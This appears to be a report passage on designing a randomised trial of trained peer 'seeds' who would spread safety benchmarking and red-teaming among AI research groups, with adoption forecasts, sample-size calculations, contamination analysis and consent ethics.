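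In a follow-up, *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) led discussions of data management in 19 laboratories, without peer mentors or randomisation, and examined documents as well as attitudes. Attitudes improved about as much as in the first trial, which suggests that the mentors had not been essential. But of the 12 laboratories that supplied their written data plans from both before and after the discussions, nine had changed nothing and two had made only minor changes. In interviews, some members said their habits had improved even though the plan had not. In a trial of safety evaluation, relying on surveys could therefore suggest success when little had changed, and looking only at policy documents could miss a real change.

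### From 41 teams to a forecast

Suppose 30 of 100 teams already run a safety benchmark on their models. The median gain in the Cochrane review of hospital trials was 10.8 percentage points, which would raise the number to about 41 teams. The middle half of those trials had gains of 3.5 to 14.6 points, which would give about 34 to 45 teams.

This calculation assumes that every team has its own trained leader, as the hospitals did. It also counts teams, whereas the hospital trials counted how many patients received a treatment. The share of a team's models that it tests would be a closer equivalent. The gain is measured against similar teams without a leader, so if outside pressure alone raises the number of teams using safety evaluation from 30 to 40 over the year, a typical clinical gain would bring it to about 51.

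The best starting point for a forecast is 7.1 points, the median gain in trials where both groups received other help and one also had opinion leaders. Machine learning researchers already have free testing software and published instructions, so a seed would also add to existing help. A gain of 7.1 points gives 37 teams instead of 41.

Several differences between doctors and AI researchers lower the figure. Most of the benefit of a safety test goes to strangers, and many engineers need permission to spend time on one. Some don't think the subject concerns them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible-AI processes. The researchers had planned to improve its templates and checklists, but found that the staff's detachment and resistance were the more pressing problem. They observed only about 22 hours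 of meetings at one organisation, so this may not be typical.

Researchers also rate colleagues' support below other kinds of help. In the survey of open research practices by Pennington and colleagues, 52% of respondents said incentives from funders, institutions or regulators would help them, compared with 28% for support from senior researchers and 10% for support from junior ones. People may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them, but these answers give no reason to expect seeding to work better among researchers than it did in hospitals.

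Other differences raise the figure. A seed can send a colleague a working script in a minute, and once the script is in the team's repository, it can run on every later model. A starting level of 30% leaves plenty of room to improve. A coming conference requirement would make people more eager to learn. AI agents that can install and repair a benchmark make adoption easier, although they also make the seed's help less valuable.

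The reasons to expect a smaller gain seem slightly stronger, so the forecast for benchmarks is six extra teams rather than seven. The table gives forecasts for four outcomes, one year after training somebody in every team. The starting levels are assumptions and the ranges are judgements. Each range should have about a four in five chance of containing the true average gain.

| Outcome | Teams out of 100 without the programme | Extra teams with it | Range |
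|---|---|---|---|
| Most members can name a suitable safety test and explain how to run it | 50 | 15 | 5 to 30 |
| The team runs a ready-made benchmark on a new model | 30 | 6 | 0 to 13 |
| The team red-teams a new model and records how | 10 | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| A test result delays or changes a release | 5 | Fewer than 1 | 0 to 2 |

Awareness gets the highest forecast because training has often increased conversation and knowledge more than it changed behaviour, as in the Ugandan HIV trial. Deng and colleagues find that awareness of responsible AI has grown in companies since about 2022, but that many studies still report a lack of skills and training. The gap between awareness and use can be much smaller for a practice that is already routine. Pennington and colleagues found that 89% of the computing researchers they surveyed knew of open code and 72% had used it.

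The forecast gain for red-teaming is smaller partly because fewer teams start with it. Going from 30 teams to 36 multiplies the odds of adoption by 1.31, and the same change in odds would take red-teaming from 10 teams to about 13. Red-teaming also takes more time and more often needs a manager's consent, which lowers the forecast from three extra teams to two. This is the least certain of the four figures, because personal help may matter more for learning a craft than for using a script. Release decisions should barely change, since seeds seldom have authority over them.

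These gains shrink if the programme can't afford a seed in every team. With seeds in 20 of the 100 teams, a six-point gain in each seeded team amounts to 1.2 extra teams. If contagion added 11% to that, as it did to the effect of marketing in the study of Manhattan doctors, the total would be 1.3. Even if spillover raised use by one point in each of the other 80 teams, the total would be two. A programme that trains a few people to change a whole field needs far more spillover than anyone has measured among professionals.

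### A trial with research groups as units

A trial could recruit university groups, start-ups and open-source projects that release at least one model a year. It would randomly assign whole groups to one of four arms, after sorting them by size, type of employer and whether they already test their models. In a group of 20 people, the seeded arms would each train four:

- **Random seeds:** the organisers draw four names.
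- **Friend-nominated seeds:** they draw four names, ask each person to list colleagues, and train one colleague picked at random from each list.
- **Clustered seeds:** they draw one name and train that person with three close colleagues.
- **No seeds:** the group gets the same software and written instructions as the others, and training a year later.

The design includes a clustered arm because, in simulations in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, neighbouring seeds did better on clustered networks when a single contact rarely persuaded anyone. A trial could test for this pattern by checking whether clustered seeds do relatively better for red-teaming than for benchmarks.

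If every group gets the same software, the trial measures what the seeds add. The comparison groups should get nothing else, because repeated surveys and counselling may have hidden the effects of earlier programmes. Comparison groups that expect training next year may put off testing until then, which would make the seeds look more effective than they are.

Two coders would judge adoption from the papers, model cards and repositories that each group produced during the year, without knowing which arm the group was in. They would look for test settings and raw results, and ignore general statements about safety. An assistant would first remove names and any wording from the training materials, since a familiar template could reveal the arm. The coders would be human because automated searches can miss most of what researchers post, as in the survey of social scientists.

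The coders would then score quality separately from adoption, because a single combined score could hide a fall in quality. They could give one point each for choosing a test that fits the model's likely uses, reporting the version and settings, stating the number of attempts, including failed cases, and explaining what the test cannot show. If seeding raised adoption from 30% to 40% but the average quality score fell from four points to two, it would have spread careless testing.

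The organisers should register the design and analysis publicly before they start, so that they cannot later pick the outcome that happened to improve. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that machine learning conferences do not require this, and even the NeurIPS checklist has no question about it.

### How many groups the trial needs

Suppose *p*₁ is the share of people who adopt without seeds and *p*₂ the share who adopt with them. If everybody decided independently, the number of people needed in each arm would be

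*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists (its power). For 30% against 40.8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4515 / 0.0117, or about 304 people per arm.

But members of a group influence each other and share a supervisor, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty strangers. The within-group correlation ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (everyone in a group does the same). With *m* people in each group, an arm needs

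number of groups = *n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*.

For groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the term in brackets is 1.95, which raises the number of people needed from 304 to 593, or 30 groups. The table shows how quickly the number rises for smaller gains and more similar colleagues.

| Gain from a starting level of 30% | People per arm if independent | Groups of 20 per arm, ρ = 0.05 | Groups of 20 per arm, ρ = 0.20 |
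|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 points (clinical median) | 304 | 30 | 73 |
| 7.1 points (leaders on top of other help) | 691 | 68 | 166 |
| 6 points (forecast for benchmarks) | 961 | 94 | 231 |
| 3.5 points (lower quartile) | 2,773 | 271 | 666 |

The column for 0.20 may be more realistic, because if eight members of a group co-write a paper that includes a safety test, all eight become adopters at once. Counting papers or models instead of people would avoid some of this duplication but leave fewer observations per group.

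With four arms of 30 groups each, the trial would need 120 groups and 2,400 people. Comparing the 90 seeded groups with the 30 unseeded groups would detect an average gain of about 8.6 points or more, but the forecast gain is smaller than that. Differences between kinds of seed are probably smaller than the difference between seeds and no seeds, so this trial would be very unlikely to detect them.

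A better analysis could get more information from each group. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* points out that people picked at random are sometimes the same people friend nomination could have picked. In the first Honduras trial, the random seeds had more connections on average than the named friends in three of eight matched comparisons. Instead of comparing the two arms directly, an analyst can weight each group by how likely each method was to choose its seeds, so that nearly every group provides information about both methods. In some analyses, this weighting helped more than a fourfold increase in the number of groups would have. It can't help much where everyone in a group works with everyone else, because the methods then choose much the same people.

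Recruiting enough groups would be hard. About 7% of the laboratories that Plemmons and colleagues approached for the first trial enrolled and completed it, even with a $1,000 travel grant for each laboratory. At that rate, organisers would have to approach about 1,700 groups to get 120. In the follow-up, 968 laboratory heads received invitations and 19 laboratories finished. At that 2% rate, organisers would have to approach about 6,000 groups. The participating laboratories also had only five or six participants each. With five people per group and a correlation of 0.05, each arm needs 73 groups instead of 30.

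Some groups will also release no model during the year. A randomised trial listed by the Peer Review Congress is testing whether an open-science checklist makes papers more reproducible. By June 2025, half of the 78 manuscripts with a decision had been rejected and so never reached the reproducibility check. Organisers who can't recruit several hundred groups should drop two of the seeded arms and first test whether seeding works at all.

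### Why a few large companies are not enough

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have thousands of engineers between them, but three companies are too few for the trial. As groups get larger, the number of groups needed per arm approaches *n* × ρ and never falls below it. For a gain of 10.8 points and a correlation of 0.05, that is 304 × 0.05, or at least 16 companies per arm. If one executive makes the decision for the whole company, the correlation is close to 1 and the number approaches 304.

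Suppose eight companies agreed and the organisers seeded four, which they could choose in 70 ways. If seeding had no effect, the seeded companies would all do better than the others, or all do worse, in 2 of those 70 choices, or about 3% of the time. Any less complete separation between the two groups would miss the usual 5% standard, so a single careless company among the seeded four could keep the trial from meeting it.

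Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025) explain in *Experimenting with Networks* that a network experiment needs many people in similar positions whose results are nearly independent. If seeding anyone in a network informs almost everybody, the whole network has in effect received one treatment, and no comparison within it can reveal the effect. Randomising teams within one company has this problem because the teams share managers, chat channels and code.

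A pilot at a large company could still show whether engineers accept the training, how long a test takes them and what managers object to. It could also provide an estimate of the within-group correlation, the least certain number in the calculation.

### When authors belong to two groups

Contamination occurs when the practice reaches people in the comparison groups. Suppose a student in a group without seeds writes a paper with a trained researcher from another university, and the paper includes a safety benchmark. The programme caused this adoption, but it counts towards the comparison arm, so the difference between the arms shrinks.

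Weinstein and Nevo (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference*, work out the size of this error for trials that train some people and then follow their contacts. Let *p* be the chance that any potential seed receives training, and π the chance that a contact knows at least one trained person, including people the researchers don't know about. If the true spillover is the same for everyone, the trial will on average report

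true spillover × (1 − π) / (1 − *p*).

If half of the potential seeds receive training and each contact knows only one of them, π equals *p* and the estimate is correct. If each contact knows two, π rises to 75% and the estimate is only half of the true spillover. If each knows three, the estimate is a quarter of the true spillover, so a real gain of 4 points among untrained researchers would look like 1 point. Weinstein and Nevo reanalysed an HIV trial among people who inject drugs and found that ignoring contamination may have led to an underestimate of the spillover and an overestimate of the direct effect.

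The formula assumes that one trained contact has the same effect as several, which may be wrong for red-teaming. The number of hidden ties is also unknown, so Weinstein and Nevo recommend repeating the calculation for a range of plausible numbers, or asking participants at the end whom else they knew.

Organisers can prevent much of the problem when they choose the groups. They would map co-authors and shared code projects, merge groups that overlap heavily, and calculate the share of all ties that stay inside a group, a measure defined in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026). The true share is probably lower than the calculated one, because most contact at work leaves no trace in papers.

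Choosing groups that are far apart helps more. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) describes designs that treat a few well-separated people and measure their untreated contacts. Someone with ten contacts has a 35% chance of knowing no trained person if one in ten researchers is trained, but less than a 0.1% chance if half are. A trial of 120 groups drawn from thousands could therefore keep most of its comparison groups from having contact with trained researchers, while a trial that enrolled every group in a small subfield could not.

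Measuring spillover inside a group also requires a fair comparison, because the untrained members of a seeded group are those the organisers didn't pick as seeds, and they may be less connected or less keen than average. In each group without seeds, the organisers should pick four people by the same method but not train them. They can then estimate the spillover by comparing the remaining 16 people in each kind of group, and the effect on the seeds themselves by comparing the trained picks with the untrained ones.

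To measure spillover between groups, the organisers would record each paper's authors and assign the paper to a group by a rule set in advance, such as choosing the group that maintains the code. They could then check whether members of the no-seed groups adopted more often when they had a co-author in a seeded group. They would compare only people with the same number of co-authors in the trial, because researchers with more co-authors are more likely both to have one in a seeded group and to hear about new tests from other people.

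The choice of statistical method can also distort estimates of spillover. Sakamoto and Shimizu (2025), in *Design-Based and Network Sampling-Based Uncertainties in Network Experiments*, surveyed 29 network experiments in leading economics journals and found that all of them used ordinary regression to estimate spillover. When a regression includes several overlapping measures, such as the share of trained friends and the share of trained friends of friends, it can attribute the effect of one to another. Missing ties make this worse, and the resulting estimate can exaggerate spillover or reverse its direction. A single yes-or-no measure of exposure, chosen in advance, gives less detail, but its results are easier to trust.

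### Consent, sponsors and trust

The follow-up by Plemmons and colleagues used a workable consent procedure. They asked the head of each laboratory first and then every member, and enrolled the laboratory only if more than half of its members agreed. People who declined could attend the discussion but did not take the surveys. But a student may find it hard to refuse something a supervisor has already accepted, so members should reply privately to the organisers, who should never tell the supervisor who declined.

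Friend nomination also collects the names of people who have not agreed to take part. The organisers could send each of them a neutral invitation and delete the names of those who decline. Reading public papers and repositories is less intrusive, but people may still object to strangers grading their work. The organisers should tell every group from the start that coders will read and grade its work, and should not identify any group in the published results.

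The stronger objection is that seeding uses friendship to persuade. Suppose a researcher recommends a benchmark over lunch, and her colleagues later learn that a foundation trained her to start such conversations. They may feel used, and discount both the benchmark and whatever she recommends next. In a small field, the distrust could spread to people outside the programme, including safety researchers whose advice had no sponsor. Nobody appears to have measured this harm among AI researchers, but it is serious because the method depends on colleagues' trust.

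Most of the objection goes away if seeds tell their colleagues that they took a course, who paid for it and what they were asked to do. This openness may make them less persuasive, so a covert trial might measure a larger effect. But that measurement would be of little practical use, because a programme that runs for years across many groups could not stay secret. The trial can still hide the arm assignments from the coders without hiding anything from the participants.

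Sponsors need the same openness. The report of the 2020 laboratory trial disclosed that three of its researchers worked for the nonprofit behind the software demonstrated in the training. A safety trial would face sharper conflicts of interest, because an AI company might prefer tests that its own models pass, and a foundation concerned about extreme risks might favour tests for those risks over tests for bias. An independent panel could choose the tests, and the sponsor should have no power to delay or change the results.

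Organisers can fairly pay seeds for their time, but a bonus for each colleague who adopts safety evaluation would encourage them to pester people and count worthless tests. Seeds also take risks that villagers with vitamin tickets did not. A student who finds a dangerous fault in her supervisor's model may have to choose between reporting it and keeping the supervisor's support. The organisers should give her someone outside the group to consult and let her leave the programme without explaining why.
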